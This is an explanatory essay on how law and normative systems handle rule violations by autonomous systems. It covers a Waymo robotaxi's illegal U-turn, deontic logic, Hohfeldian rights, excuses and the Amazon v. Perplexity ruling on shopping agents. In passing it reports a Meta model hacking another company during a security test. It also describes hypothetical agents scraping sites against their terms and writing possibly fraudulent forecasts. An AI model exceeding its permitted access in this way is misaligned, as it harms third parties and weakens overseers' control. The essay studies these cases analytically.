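# When Autonomous Systems Break Rules: Violated Rights and Duties, and How Normative Systems Should Respond

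## Norms, rights and duties for machines that act on their own

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its own actions within a task. Examples include driverless cars and software agents (AI models that use tools, accounts and networks to pursue a goal). Because no person directs each step, such a system can break a traffic law, overspend a budget or deny people something they have a right to, without anyone deciding that it should. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists have studied what should happen in such cases.

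A police stop in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco, is a small and harmless example of the problem. In late September 2025, Sergeant Scott Smithmatungol and his partner were looking for drunk drivers when a car made a U-turn in front of them, from a left-turn-only lane and beside a no-U-turn sign. They put their lights on, and the car that pulled over was an empty driverless taxi from Alphabet's Waymo. Levenson and Rosenhall report in the New York Times that the officers told a Waymo representative about the turn over the car's two-way communication system. The police department explained on Facebook that the officers' citation books had no "box for 'robot'", so they left without writing a ticket.

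California police could leave a parking ticket on an empty car, but for a moving violation they could cite only a human driver or operator, as Smithmatungol explained in Newsday (2025). Such citations went to a licensed person and counted against that person's licence, a spokesman for the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said in the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed*. Since July 2026 officers have been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer instead. In Arizona the police could have written a ticket for the same turn on the spot, because state law lets them cite a driverless vehicle as they would an ordinary driver. California already prohibited the turn in 2025, but it had no rule about who answers for a moving violation when a car has no human driver or operator.

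What did the car's turn violate, if no person made it? Did the car commit the violation, or did Waymo, which developed the driving system and ran the taxi service? What should happen in response, when the usual penalty assumes someone has a licence to lose?

Researchers were discussing such questions before robotaxis were common, including at a workshop on the rights and duties of autonomous agents held in Montpellier on 28 August 2012, alongside the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence. The preface to Boissier, Bonnet and Tessier's *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Rights and Duties of Autonomous Agents* (2012) lists "rights and duties vs failures" as one of sixteen themes. None of the seven accepted papers had "failure" in its title, but one, by Florian Gros, Catherine Tessier and Thierry Pichevin, touched on the subject while discussing armed robots. They wrote that no law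 existed specifically for robots, and that somebody would have to settle what to do when robots break existing laws.

### Norms and normative systems

Gros and his co-authors also explain what "autonomous" means here. For Kant, an autonomous being sets its own ends and gives itself the law it follows. Robots have a more limited autonomy, "of means, not of end". A robotaxi selects the lane, the gap in traffic and the moment to turn, but the passenger chooses the destination and the company has chosen to run taxis. *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024) uses a still weaker definition, under which autonomous technology is whatever can drive a vehicle without a human operator's active physical control or monitoring. On all of these accounts except Kant's, a person or an organisation set the machine its task, which matters when deciding who should answer for the machine.

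A norm is a rule that makes something obligatory, forbidden or permitted in given circumstances. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, treats the three as interdefinable. Writing O for "it is obligatory that", F for "it is forbidden that" and P for "it is permitted that",

O(A) ≡ F(¬A) ≡ ¬P(¬A).

If U stands for making a U-turn at that intersection in San Bruno, the sign means F(U), which is equivalent to both O(¬U) and ¬P(U). The formula does not specify what happens if U occurs anyway.

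Logrippo (2007), in *Normative Systems*, contrasts two ancient codes. "Thou shalt not steal" is a general requirement. The code of Hammurabi consists almost entirely of rules with an event, a condition and an action. For example, if someone steals an ox or a sheep, and it belongs to a god or to the court, the thief pays thirtyfold. Logrippo thinks a society could run on rules of Hammurabi's type alone, whereas enforcing a bare requirement seems to depend on further rules for when somebody breaks it. A no-U-turn sign is a requirement, and in California in 2025 a further rule let an officer who saw a driver ignore the sign cite that driver. In San Bruno, two officers saw a car make an illegal U-turn, but the car had no human driver, so the rule's condition was not met and no citation followed.

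A normative system is a set of norms together with the bodies or programs that apply them. Scholars disagree about whether it also includes the agents whom the norms govern. Jones and Sergot's 1993 definition, quoted by Logrippo, refers to the interacting agents themselves, whether humans or computers, so far as norms govern their behaviour. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2006), in *Introduction to Normative Multiagent Systems*, object to a later definition of this type because they think a normative system does not contain the agents. Their usage suits road traffic better. The Vehicle Code, the police, the courts and the DMV make up the normative system, and drivers and driverless cars are subject to it. The DMV has real power in this system. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's cars from state freeways as an "imminent hazard", as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous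 vehicles from state freeways*.

### Regimentation and enforcement

There are two ways to get an autonomous system to conform to a norm. Regimentation makes a violation impossible by design. Enforcement leaves the violation possible, forbids it, and attaches consequences to it. (*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) uses "regimented" and "regulated" enforcement for the same contrast.)

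The difference between regimentation and enforcement can be stated formally. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) models a group of interacting programs as a transition system, a set of states with the possible moves between them. A run of the system is a path through the states, and it violates a norm if and only if the norm's violation condition holds in some state on the path. If R is the set of all possible paths and V is the set of violating paths, regimentation reduces the system to R∖V, so a rule about how to respond to violations would never apply. Enforcement leaves R unchanged and penalizes the paths in V, typically with something like a fine.

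Programmers tend to think in the first way. Logrippo observes that in computing, to call a behaviour forbidden just means that it will not take place. For example, a firewall rule that prohibits all traffic from some address keeps that traffic from getting through. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the California DMV's 2026 deployment rules, takes a similar approach to robotaxis. It requires a manufacturer to certify that its cars are "designed to be incapable" of driving themselves outside their operational design domain, the roads and conditions for which it built them.

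*Governing Governance* (2017), a dissertation on the design of institutions, gives two reasons not to regiment every norm, for example by building cars that cannot make an illegal U-turn. Regimentation assumes that somebody can build the barrier, and it leaves no room for exceptions when the norm ought to give way, such as speeding in an emergency. Both reasons apply to driving. Keeping a car inside a mapped area is comparatively easy, because the software mainly has to know where the car is. Keeping it from ever making a forbidden turn would take a system that never misses or misreads a sign. *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports an everyday example of an exception from Chris Ludwick, a product director at Waymo. A driver must not cross a double yellow line and must not obstruct traffic either. If both rules were hard constraints,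 a car behind a stopped delivery truck would have no permitted move. Waymo's cars now go round the truck, as a human driver would.

California's regulators evidently accepted the need for exceptions. For traffic law in general, the manufacturer certifies only that it has designed the driving system to comply, "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of occupants or other road users. The rules on the design domain are more telling, because they provide for violations even where they demand regimentation. The manufacturer must certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside the domain, but it must also describe how the driving system will react when a car is outside it, which can happen if the weather changes during a trip or a barrier fails.

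A system of norms has to cover violations, while a system of constraints doesn't need to, because none can occur within its model. In 1993 Meyer and Wieringa, two computer scientists whom Boella and colleagues quote, complained that designers usually ruled out illegal behaviour in their specifications, when it was very important to specify what should happen if it occurred anyway. Boella and colleagues conclude that because norms are soft constraints, somebody has to monitor the agents' conduct and impose the sanctions. A later definition of the field, in the *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, explicitly includes the detection of violations.

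A norm that responds to a violation may itself be broken, so it may need another norm to back it up. *Governing Governance* gives the example of a train passenger, who should buy a ticket before boarding. A passenger who boards without one should pay a fine, and if the passenger refuses to pay, the guard should put them off the train. In San Bruno, a sign stated the first norm and officers in a patrol car monitored compliance, but the penalty for breaking that norm could not be applied to anybody.

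### Claims, liberties, powers and immunities

When a machine lets people down, they usually say that they had a right to something and did not get it, rather than that the machine broke a rule. The standard tool for connecting rights with rules comes from the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld. In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), he sorted legal positions into four pairs of correlatives, so that whenever one party holds the first position in a pair, another party holds the second. Many later writers prefer "claim", "liberty" and "no-claim" to his "right", "privilege" and "no-right".

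**Claim and duty.** If a robotaxi company promises to collect a passenger from the address she requests, she has a claim against the company to be collected there, and the company has a duty to her to do it. A San Francisco customer complained to Bindley that Waymo's cars would wait across the street instead. Whether that infringed a right or was merely a nuisance depends on what Waymo had promised.

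**Liberty and no-claim.** A user sends a software agent to buy a printer. The agent fills baskets at ten shops, compares the totals and abandons nine of the baskets. The user is at liberty to shop this way, and the nine shops have no claim to a sale.

**Power and liability.** Under AB 1777, an emergency official can send a robotaxi company a message that closes off an area, say around a fire on a passenger's route. Within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It had no such duty before the message arrived. The official has a power to create the duty, and the company is under a liability to have it created. (Lawyers more often use "liability" for having to answer for a violation, usually by paying. Hohfeld's sense is wider and implies no fault.)

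**Immunity and disability.** A buyer tells a shop that his agent may spend at most $200 on a printer, but the shop accepts the agent's order for a $900 model. Under ordinary principles of agency, the buyer owes nothing, because the shop cannot put him in debt by accepting an order it knows he did not authorise. This legal inability is the shop's disability, and the buyer's corresponding protection is his immunity.

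Hohfeld added a table of opposites. A party without a claim has a no-claim, and a party without an immunity is under a liability. Liberty and duty are opposites too, though here the content needs care, since the liberty to do something is the absence of a duty *not* to do it. With D(x, y, A) for "x has a duty to y to do A", and C and L for claim and liberty in the same form,

C(x, y, A) ≡ D(y, x, A) and L(x, y, A) ≡ ¬D(x, y, ¬A).

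Most familiar rights combine several of these elements, as molecules combine atoms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's comparison. A passenger who books a ride has a claim to the journey, probably a power to cancel it, and perhaps an immunity against a change of fare halfway. Knowing which element failed helps in choosing a remedy, because a broken promise and an order that never bound anyone call for different ones. The scheme is harder to apply to the San Bruno turn. An oncoming cyclist would clearly have had a claim that the car not turn, but on an empty road the duty seems to be owed to the public at large.

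### Three meanings of "the system's duty"

In all four examples, the parties are people, companies or officials. The taxi and the software agent carry out, or fail to carry out, someone else's duties. But it is natural to say that a driverless car "must" stop at a red light, and this can mean three things.

The word "rule" may refer to a design rule, which the developer designs the system's behaviour to satisfy. Waymo uses the word this way when it calls its driving system "designed to respect the rules of the road". If a car departs from a design rule, the product has not worked as intended, but that alone does not wrong anyone.

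It may refer to a legal duty of the developer or operator, which can differ a good deal from the traffic rule. A human driver's duty at a no-U-turn sign is not to make a U-turn. Under California's 2026 rules, the manufacturer's duties include certifying that it has designed the driving system to comply with traffic law, updating the system by the date a change in that law takes effect, and having a process for keeping its maps current. Suppose a city puts up a new no-U-turn sign and the company neglects its maps for a month. A car that makes a U-turn there may match its specification while the company is in breach of its duty. Conversely, if a sensor fails in a way no reasonable test would have caught, the car departs from its design rule, but the company may have done everything the law required.

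A car with an empty driver's seat still has a legal operator. AB 1777 defines the operator as the person who "causes the autonomous technology to engage", which was presumably Waymo on the night in San Bruno. But the citation required a driving licence, which a company does not have.

The remark may instead refer to a moral duty that the machine itself has. Causing harm is not enough to show that a machine has such a duty. Gros and colleagues distinguish causal responsibility, which a malfunctioning toaster has for a house fire, from moral responsibility, which a soldier has for willingly shooting an innocent person. In their sense, moral responsibility requires a conscious and willing agent that can decide without referring to a higher authority and that others can judge by its purposes. They concluded in 2012 that no robot qualified. Whether any machine could have duties is still disputed.

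Much of the confusion about the San Bruno stop comes from mixing up these meanings. People who say "the robot broke the law and got away with it" blame the car for departing from a design rule as if it were a moral agent, and they overlook the company, which could have a legal duty. The car may not even have departed from its design. Ludwick told Bindley that Waymo had been making its cars "confidently assertive" because overly passive ones disrupt traffic, though he would not discuss particular incidents. The turn may have been an error of perception or mapping, or it may have resulted from a trade-off that engineers made on purpose, in which case Waymo would have more to answer for. Levenson and Rosenhall report that the company reviewed the stop and took "immediate steps to address this", but they give no cause, and the two officers looking into the empty car had no way to find one.

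## What counts as a violated duty or a failed right

Calling the San Bruno U-turn a violation means that a norm applied at that place and time and that the U-turn broke it. The definition does not require harm, blame or punishment, so an act can be a violation even if it is harmless, nobody notices it, or the agent has an excellent excuse.

Most norms apply only while some condition holds. A driver's duty to yield begins when a car with right of way approaches and ends once that car has passed. Tufis and Ganascia, in proceedings edited by Boissier and colleagues, built this into their design for a norm-following program. The program stores general norms, each with an activation condition and an expiration condition, and keeps a separate list of the norms currently in force. It adds a norm to that list when its information indicates that the activation condition holds and the expiration condition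 does not.

It is sensible to build a program that uses its beliefs to decide which norms to follow, but whether a norm actually applies has to depend on the facts. If a car's camera misses a no-U-turn sign, the car never forms the belief that the sign is there, so its own list of violations doesn't include the U-turn it then makes. The sign still forbids the turn. The car's mistake matters only later, when someone asks whether the violation is excused.

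Exceptions written into a norm also affect whether it applies. If a sign bans U-turns between seven and nine in the morning, a U-turn at midnight does not violate the norm. A justification, by contrast, is a reason for breaking a norm that did apply.

### Anderson's reduction

In the 1950s the American logician Alan Ross Anderson used the idea of a violation to define obligation. On his account, p is obligatory if and only if, necessarily, there is a violation if p fails:

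O(p) ≡ □(¬p → V).

The box means "necessarily", and V is a constant meaning "a violation has occurred". With U for the U-turn, the prohibition becomes □(U → V), so the turn cannot take place without a violation. Anderson also assumed that violations are avoidable (◇¬V), so nobody can have both a duty to do p and a duty not to, because O(p) and O(¬p) together would make V true in every possible situation.

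The reduction distinguishes norms from constraints, because p can be obligatory and still not happen. It also separates a violation from any response to it, if V is read correctly. Anderson at first took V to stand for a sanction, but no sanction followed the turn in San Bruno, so on that reading the turn was not forbidden.

The formula does not define violation, because it takes V for granted. It also produces odd duties. If a car must stop, then by the formula it must stop or hit the cyclist, since a car that does neither has failed to stop. (This is a version of a puzzle from the Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross.) A single V is too crude for practical use, because it does not identify who broke which norm, when, or how many times. If a robotaxi runs a red light and then blocks an ambulance, V is already true after the red light, and blocking the ambulance does not change it. The formula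 also does not work when two authorities demand opposite things, as when a user tells a software agent to buy from a shop that forbids agents to enter.

### Deadlines, continuing duties and repeated violations

Later logicians attached a label to V for each norm, which helped with conflicts and with some puzzles about duties that arise from broken duties, of which Chisholm's paradox is the best known. They still could not represent an agent that breaks the same norm twice. Mellema and Dignum (2022), in *Linking sanctions to norms in practice*, solved this for computer simulations of societies by replacing the constant with an operator they call a violation modality:

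Viol(i, a, t_b, t_v, φ).

This means that agent a violated norm i at time t_v by bringing about φ, which had counted as a violation since t_b. The time stamp makes each violation unique. In the model, time is a tree in which every state has one past and many possible futures.

The operator has one version for acts and another for omissions. An agent violates a prohibition by act if it brought about φ in the step just before t_v and the resulting state counts as a violation under the norm. An omission needs a deadline, because until then the agent can still comply. Under California's AB 1777, an emergency official's message activates a robotaxi company's duty to direct its cars out of an area within two minutes. If the company sends no instruction, it violates the duty once the two minutes have passed, but not before, even if every car is still inside. Without a deadline, nobody could ever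 be shown to have broken a positive duty, which is presumably why contracts that set no date are commonly read as requiring performance within a reasonable time.

For duties that recur, such as paying rent, Mellema and Dignum count. An earlier logic of deadlines could not handle rent, because a single payment ruled out any violation from then on. In theirs, a new violation occurs at a deadline if the agent has not performed since the previous one and

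deadlines so far > performances so far + earlier violations.

If a tenant pays in January and misses February, she has had two deadlines, which is more than one payment plus zero earlier violations, so February is a violation. If she had paid twice in January, the total would be two and February would be covered. But the rule gives the wrong result if she pays February's rent ten days late and then pays nothing in March. She has paid since the last deadline, and three deadlines are not more than two payments plus one violation, so her late payment counts towards March and the missed payment is not a violation under the rule. A programmer who used the rule would have to describe late payments differently from punctual ones.

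When a duty continues over time, one long breach can count as many violations. Suppose a robotaxi company must keep its cars out of a closed area until the closure ends. If one car stays inside for an hour, the model produces a new violation at every time step, so the total depends on the step length the programmer chose. Legal systems must also choose how to count, and a statute that fines a company for each day of a breach sets the step at one day.

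Two other properties of the operator match ordinary thinking about wrongs. First, once a violation has occurred, it remains true in every later state that it occurred. The logic records any repair or punishment as a further fact, which doesn't erase the violation. Second, violating a duty to stop doesn't imply violating a duty to "stop or hit the cyclist". The operator handles causation less well. In an example about littering in a plaza, an agent commits two violations by throwing away one can, one for throwing the can and one for littering. Mellema and Dignum call their method of tying violations to acts preliminary, because temporal logic has no natural way to express causation.

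### Malfunction, accident and harm

A violation is distinct from a malfunction, an accident and a harm, although people often use "failure" for any bad outcome of a machine's work. A system malfunctions when it doesn't work as it is meant to. An accident is an event nobody intended, and a harm is a setback to somebody's interests.

Violating a duty or a right is different from causing harm or malfunctioning. If a software agent buys the last discounted printer in a shop and the next customer has to pay $80 more elsewhere, she is worse off, but nobody owed her that printer. A robotaxi that runs a red light at an empty junction violates a duty without harming anyone. If it ran the light because engineers had set it to cross on late ambers, it didn't malfunction either, and the fault lies in the design. A car that fails to start in its depot because of a broken sensor has malfunctioned but hasn't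 violated a duty.

An event can be both an accident and a violation. In 2026, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during a security test, after an outside testing firm's misconfiguration gave the model internet access, the Cyprus Mail reported. Nobody seems to have intended the intrusion, but the other company still had a claim that outsiders keep out of its systems, whoever turns out to be liable.

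### How each kind of right fails

Of Hohfeld's four positions (claim, liberty, power and immunity), only a claim can be violated in the strict sense. A passenger's claim to a ride corresponds to the company's duty to provide it, so if the company doesn't provide the ride, it violates both the duty and the claim. The other three positions fail in different ways, and the wrong in those cases is often the violation of a related claim.

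Failing to honour a claim is not always wrong, all things considered. Suppose a robotaxi pulls into a private driveway to let a fire engine through and cracks a paving stone. The car's operator did not honour the owner's claim that strangers stay off her land, but pulling in was the right thing to do. In *The Realm of Rights* (1990), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson says that the right in such cases is infringed, and she uses "violated" only for infringements that are also wrong. Her usage is narrower than the definition of a violated duty given above, which also covers justified breaches.

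Some philosophers reply that the owner's right always contained an exception for emergencies, so the car infringed nothing. But most people think that the owner has a claim to have the paving stone repaired, which is hard to explain if she had no right against the car. Thomson's distinction explains the claim easily, since the owner still had her right when the car drove onto the driveway. A defender of built-in exceptions could answer that her right was always a right to either an empty driveway or a repaired one. That answer is coherent, but it makes the content of a right depend on a list of emergencies that nobody could write out in advance, and a programmer would need some version of that list.

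Someone can obstruct a person's liberty without violating a duty to that person. A user is at liberty to send an agent to ten shops, but that does not oblige any shop to let it in. If a shop blocks the agent, the user's plan fails, but the shop violates no duty to him unless it had promised access. A rival who disables the agent by breaking into the user's computer does wrong the user, who has a separate claim against break-ins.

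Computer scientists met the same gap in access control, the part of a system that decides who may use a file or service. In *Contractual Access Control* (2002), Firozabadi and Sergot argue that networks whose machines are run by different organisations need a concept of entitlement as well as permission. An agent is entitled to a resource if it is permitted to use it and the controller is also obliged to grant access on request. The difference hardly matters on a single computer, where the same system grants permission and opens the file. Between organisations, the controller might refuse a permitted agent, and the refusal violates a duty only if the agent was also entitled to the resource.

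Powers fail in two ways. The first is that someone exceeds a power, as when an agent orders a $900 printer despite its user's $200 limit. The order breaches the user's instructions, but it is defective mainly because it does not bind him. The second is that someone uses a power properly but it has no effect. If an official closes an area and the robotaxi company never reads the message, the company may well still have a duty, in which case it is in breach. If the official sent the message to the wrong company, the right one never came under a duty, so its cars in the area do not violate one. Engineers who investigate cars in a closed area therefore need to know where the message went as well as where the cars were.

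A person can keep a legal immunity even when somebody ignores it. If the shop charges the user's card $900 anyway, he still owes nothing, but the money is gone and he needs his claim to get it back.

### When a right to control fails

A person who supervises an autonomous system usually has a power to change what it does, and often a claim that it will not override the change. In Boissier and colleagues' proceedings, Pizziol, Tessier and Dehais studied two cases in which such a right failed although the automation worked as designed.

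The first involved the autopilot of an MD-88 airliner. The pilot set a target altitude, which armed altitude capture, a function meant to level the aircraft off at that height. As the aircraft neared the target, the autopilot switched into its levelling mode, which disarmed altitude capture. The pilot then selected a mode that holds a constant rate of climb, which cancelled the levelling mode. Neither setting was now active to stop the climb, so the aircraft continued past the target, and the pilot said, "Oops, it didn't arm."

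The second case involved Ressac, a drone helicopter of the French aerospace laboratory Onera, in July 2011. Ressac was flying autonomously towards a waypoint, alpha, when rain began. A safety pilot, who had the right to take control at any time through a switch, did so. The software could not detect the switch's position. While flying by hand, the pilot happened to pass over alpha, so the software recorded the first leg as complete and moved to the next. The message about this never updated the operators' procedure, which had stopped when the pilot took over. When the rain ended, he handed control back and Ressac set off for the second waypoint. The operators, who expected it to resume the first leg, took its behaviour for a fault and began to panic.

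Pizziol and his co-authors define a conflict as actions that are incoherent for the system as a whole, even if each makes sense to the agent that performs it. They modelled both cases as Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between places and a step can occur only if every place leading into it holds a token. In each net, one side got stuck because it lacked a token representing something that the other side had changed without its knowledge.

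By the definition at the start of this section, neither case has to involve a violation. The autopilot was allowed to change modes without asking, and the safety pilot was allowed to take over. The pilots' power to control the machine still failed, because they could no longer predict what their commands would do. Pizziol and his co-authors propose two changes to the norms. Designers can take away an agent's right to make the hidden change alone, or they can require it to inform the other agent. If the agent had a duty to inform, the same events would include a violation. But Pizziol and his co-authors warn that a human may miss or misread the message, so an autopilot could fulfil its duty and still leave the pilot as confused as before.

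### Whose permission counts? Amazon v. Perplexity

In aviation, one organisation can usually settle who has authority over what, but on the open internet, a user may authorise an agent to enter a website whose owner forbids it. *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI*, which the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit decided on 4 August 2026, was the first case about such a conflict to reach a federal appeals court.

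Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional Assistant that can shop for the user. The browser runs on the user's own computer, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's summary, *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). When the user asks for an item on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step on the page. Amazon tried technical blocks and a letter demanding that Perplexity stop. When both failed, Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. A district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction in March 2026, and Perplexity appealed.

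Amazon had a strong precedent. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), as Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains, the same appeals court held that a platform may revoke a third party's access even if users willingly shared their passwords with that party. The idea behind the rule is sound as a matter of rights, because a permission waives only the claims of the person who gives it. A hotel guest can let a friend into her room but not into the hotel's kitchen. Similarly, an Amazon customer can waive her own objection to the Assistant reading her order history, but only Amazon can waive its claims over its servers.

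The Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction without having to weigh the two permissions. The CFAA applies to whoever "accesses" a computer, and the judges found that Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. They concluded that the user accessed Amazon with the Assistant's help. The Assistant could not have been the one accessing it, because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which doubts about a criminal statute count against liability, and worried that Amazon's reading could make criminals of ordinary users. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization.

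So the ruling does not let the user's permission override everything else. A footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate access through its terms of service for users, and the judges left open whether Perplexity might be liable in tort, the law of civil wrongs such as trespass. The indices from Mellema and Dignum's operator can roughly express the position after August, which Anderson's single V could not. Perplexity probably did not violate the norm in the CFAA. The Assistant could not have violated it, because the norm does not apply to tools. The customer who had agreed to Amazon's terms may well have violated them.

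The court's finding about access depends on the path the data takes, which is a fragile basis for deciding who acted. If a company moved the same software from the user's laptop to its own servers, it would become the one accessing the site, even though the user's instructions and the purchases stayed the same. Eric Goldman, a law teacher who added comments to McCarthy's post, expects courts to look closely at how much a provider does for its users. He expects the provider to become the legally relevant actor at some point, which he calls undefined and currently invisible.

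Amazon has since tested that point. On 10 September the appeals court rejected its further attempt to restore the ban (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Later that month Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. On 1 December a federal judge in California narrowed the suit but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

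In September Amazon also went back to blocking, this time shutting out Muse, an assistant from Meta. It showed Muse's users a notice that described access by an unauthorised agent as a breach of conditions "to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon told reporters that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at the launch that Muse could not see passwords.

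The August ruling found that the federal law against hacking and its California counterpart probably do not stop Perplexity from offering its AI shopping tool. A Perplexity spokesman then spoke of "the right of internet users to choose whatever AI they want", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools*, but in Hohfeld's terms the court recognised much less than that. Users have no claim under the ruling to have Amazon serve their agents, and by Firozabadi and Sergot's definition they are not entitled to access. If they were, the block on Muse would itself be a violation.

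### Can a machine violate a duty?

The Ninth Circuit called the Assistant a tool because of the wording of one statute. Some philosophers reach a similar conclusion about every current machine by arguing from the nature of duty. They argue that only an agent that is subject to a duty can violate it, and that such an agent must be able to recognise moral reasons, reflect on them and act on them. This is why nobody thinks that a shark has duties. Current autonomous systems also lack these abilities, so on this view they cannot violate duties.

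If rights and duties are correlative, denying that autonomous systems have duties has an awkward consequence. Suppose that a driverless car kills a pedestrian. If the car had no duty to her, it did not violate her right to life. Usually a person or company did violate it, say by putting a badly tested car on the road. But everyone involved could have taken all the care they owed. Then no one broke a duty, and the pedestrian seems to have been unlucky, like someone struck by lightning. Many people find that hard to accept, because somebody built the car and sent it out to make decisions near her.

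Thomson's work suggests a way to avoid this result, since she held that a person's rights can be violated even when no moral agent is at work. On that view the pedestrian was wronged, and she or her family has a stronger claim to compensation than a victim of mere misfortune. The philosopher Jeff McMahan objects that a falling boulder or a charging tiger cannot be subject to a moral constraint, and so cannot violate a right. A defender of Thomson would need to explain why a driverless car is more like a human driver than a tiger. Unlike a tiger, the car selects its actions in response to traffic rules, but responding to a rule is not obviously the same as being bound by it.

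Engineers might instead build systems that behave as if they had duties, by following a rulebook about people's rights. This could prevent many deaths, but it would not answer the argument, which concerns reasons as well as behaviour. A moral agent notices that a choice is a moral one, can work out what to do when the rulebook doesn't cover the case, and cares about getting it right.

Philosophers developed this argument mainly for task-specific machines such as cars and weapons, for which the premise about moral reflection is hard to dispute. The premise is less secure for software agents built on language models, which can discuss a moral conflict at length and then change course. Whether these agents understand the reasons or care about them remains open. If they do, the argument no longer applies to them, but they would not necessarily have the same duties as people.

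Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to moral duties. Companies have no conscience either, yet legislators impose legal duties on them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) imagines a start-up whose founder leaves the work to software agents. One agent scrapes websites, perhaps against their terms of service, another draws on patents, and a third writes forecasts for investors that may amount to fraud. Kolt argues that whatever the law calls these agents, their behaviour will either comply with the law or violate it, and in that sense they are already subjects of the law in practice.

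"Violate" has two senses here. An agent's behaviour can match what a norm forbids, and the agent can break a duty of its own. Kolt's example establishes only the first. Kolt also notes that recent laws in California and New York on the most advanced AI models refer to the risk of a model engaging in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. This wording compares the model's conduct with a crime without declaring the model a criminal, so it leaves open whether the model has broken a duty of its own.

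The two-step definition can be applied in the same way. An investigator can describe what the machine did and then ask whose duty that conduct was contrary to. The duty may be the developer's, the operator's or the user's, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the answer depended on the norm. If the law requires only due care, and the pedestrian was killed although everyone took it, the car's conduct was contrary to nobody's duty. Legislators can change that by giving the company a duty to prevent or pay for such deaths however careful it has been, without first deciding whether the car has a moral life.

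## Justified exceptions and excuses

Two drivers pass a speed camera at 70 km/h where the limit is 50. One is taking a man with chest pains to hospital. The other has a faulty speedometer that shows 50. Both have violated the limit, but their defences differ. The first driver has a justification, because she can argue that speeding was the right thing to do in the circumstances. The second has an excuse. He accepts that he should have driven more slowly, but he had no reason to doubt the speedometer, so it would be unfair to blame him. If the first driver is right, anyone else in her position should speed too. The second driver's excuse gives other drivers no reason to speed, and he still needs to get his speedometer repaired.

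Explaining how a violation came about does not by itself justify or excuse it. If a robotaxi speeds because its engineers tuned it to keep up with traffic, that explains the speeding, but the engineers may or may not have a justification or an excuse for that choice.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines justification, excuse and explanation by their effect on an institution, meaning whoever monitors and enforces the norms. A justification is a reason not to sanction the agent, and an excuse shows that compliance was out of the agent's control. "Explanation" is used mainly for the reasons of a protester who could have complied and does not ask to be let off. The definition of justification is rather broad, because it includes good reasons not to sanction an agent that do not make the violation right. For example, an official might drop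 a fine because the company has already compensated the victim.

### Five kinds of excuse

Boella and colleagues, as summarised by Slavkovik and colleagues, distinguish five kinds of excuse. The first is lack of knowledge, as when an overgrown branch hides a no-U-turn sign from a robotaxi's cameras. The second is lack of ability, as when a software agent must delete a customer's file by midnight but the storage provider's servers are down until morning. The third is conflicting norms, as when a customer tells a company's agent to erase her records while an auditor orders it to keep everything. The fourth is interpretation. For example, a delivery robot might take a park path that is closed to vehicles because its developer did not think a knee-high robot counted as one. The fifth is common practice, as when a robotaxi drives at 60 in a 50 zone because all the cars around it do.

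Common practice is the weakest of these defences, since a rule still applies even if people ignore it. If driving more slowly than everyone else would be dangerous, the company may have a justification, which is a better defence. Conflicting norms are hard to classify. If the auditor's order took priority, the agent was right to keep the records and may not even have had a duty to erase them. An excuse applies only if the agent chose the wrong norm in good faith.

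An excuse for a machine does not always excuse its developer. If a branch hides a sign from a self-driving car, the developer might still have known about the sign from the city's records. The developer also chooses the car's cameras and decides when they are good enough for public roads, whereas people cannot choose their eyesight. Ignorance and inability are therefore weaker excuses for a developer than for a human driver, although no developer can build a sensor that never fails.

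### Disobedience of four kinds

Slavkovik and colleagues call an intentional violation "disobedience" and divide it into four types, which they illustrate with six examples. Two of the examples are direct violations. In one, a robotaxi speeds down an empty road just to arrive sooner. In the other, a household robot with a low battery goes to recharge when its owner asks for another beer. The owner may be too drunk to notice.

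Two others are justified exceptions. A robotaxi speeds because its passenger is having a medical emergency, and a robot guide dog refuses its user's command to cross on green because a car is running the red light. In the example of civil disobedience, activists openly post pictures of female nipples on a social media platform that prohibits such pictures. They do so to teach breast self-examination and make breastfeeding more accepted, and they accept being banned. The troll is a car that always exceeds the speed limit, whatever it is, because its owner wants everyone to know he can afford the fines.

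The table shows how the four types differ from one another and from an unintentional violation, and how the institution should respond to each.

| Type | Argument offered | Publicity | Sanction | Expectation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct violation | None | Hides it | Avoids it | None | Sanction, and a check on the monitoring |
| Justified exception | Justification | Indifferent | Avoids it | That the norm will not be applied | Sanction waived or reduced |
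| Civil disobedience | Explanation | Seeks it | Accepts it | A change of rule | Sanction, and a record of the protest |
| Trolling | None | Seeks it | Welcomes it | A change of sanction | Sanction, and no say in reform |
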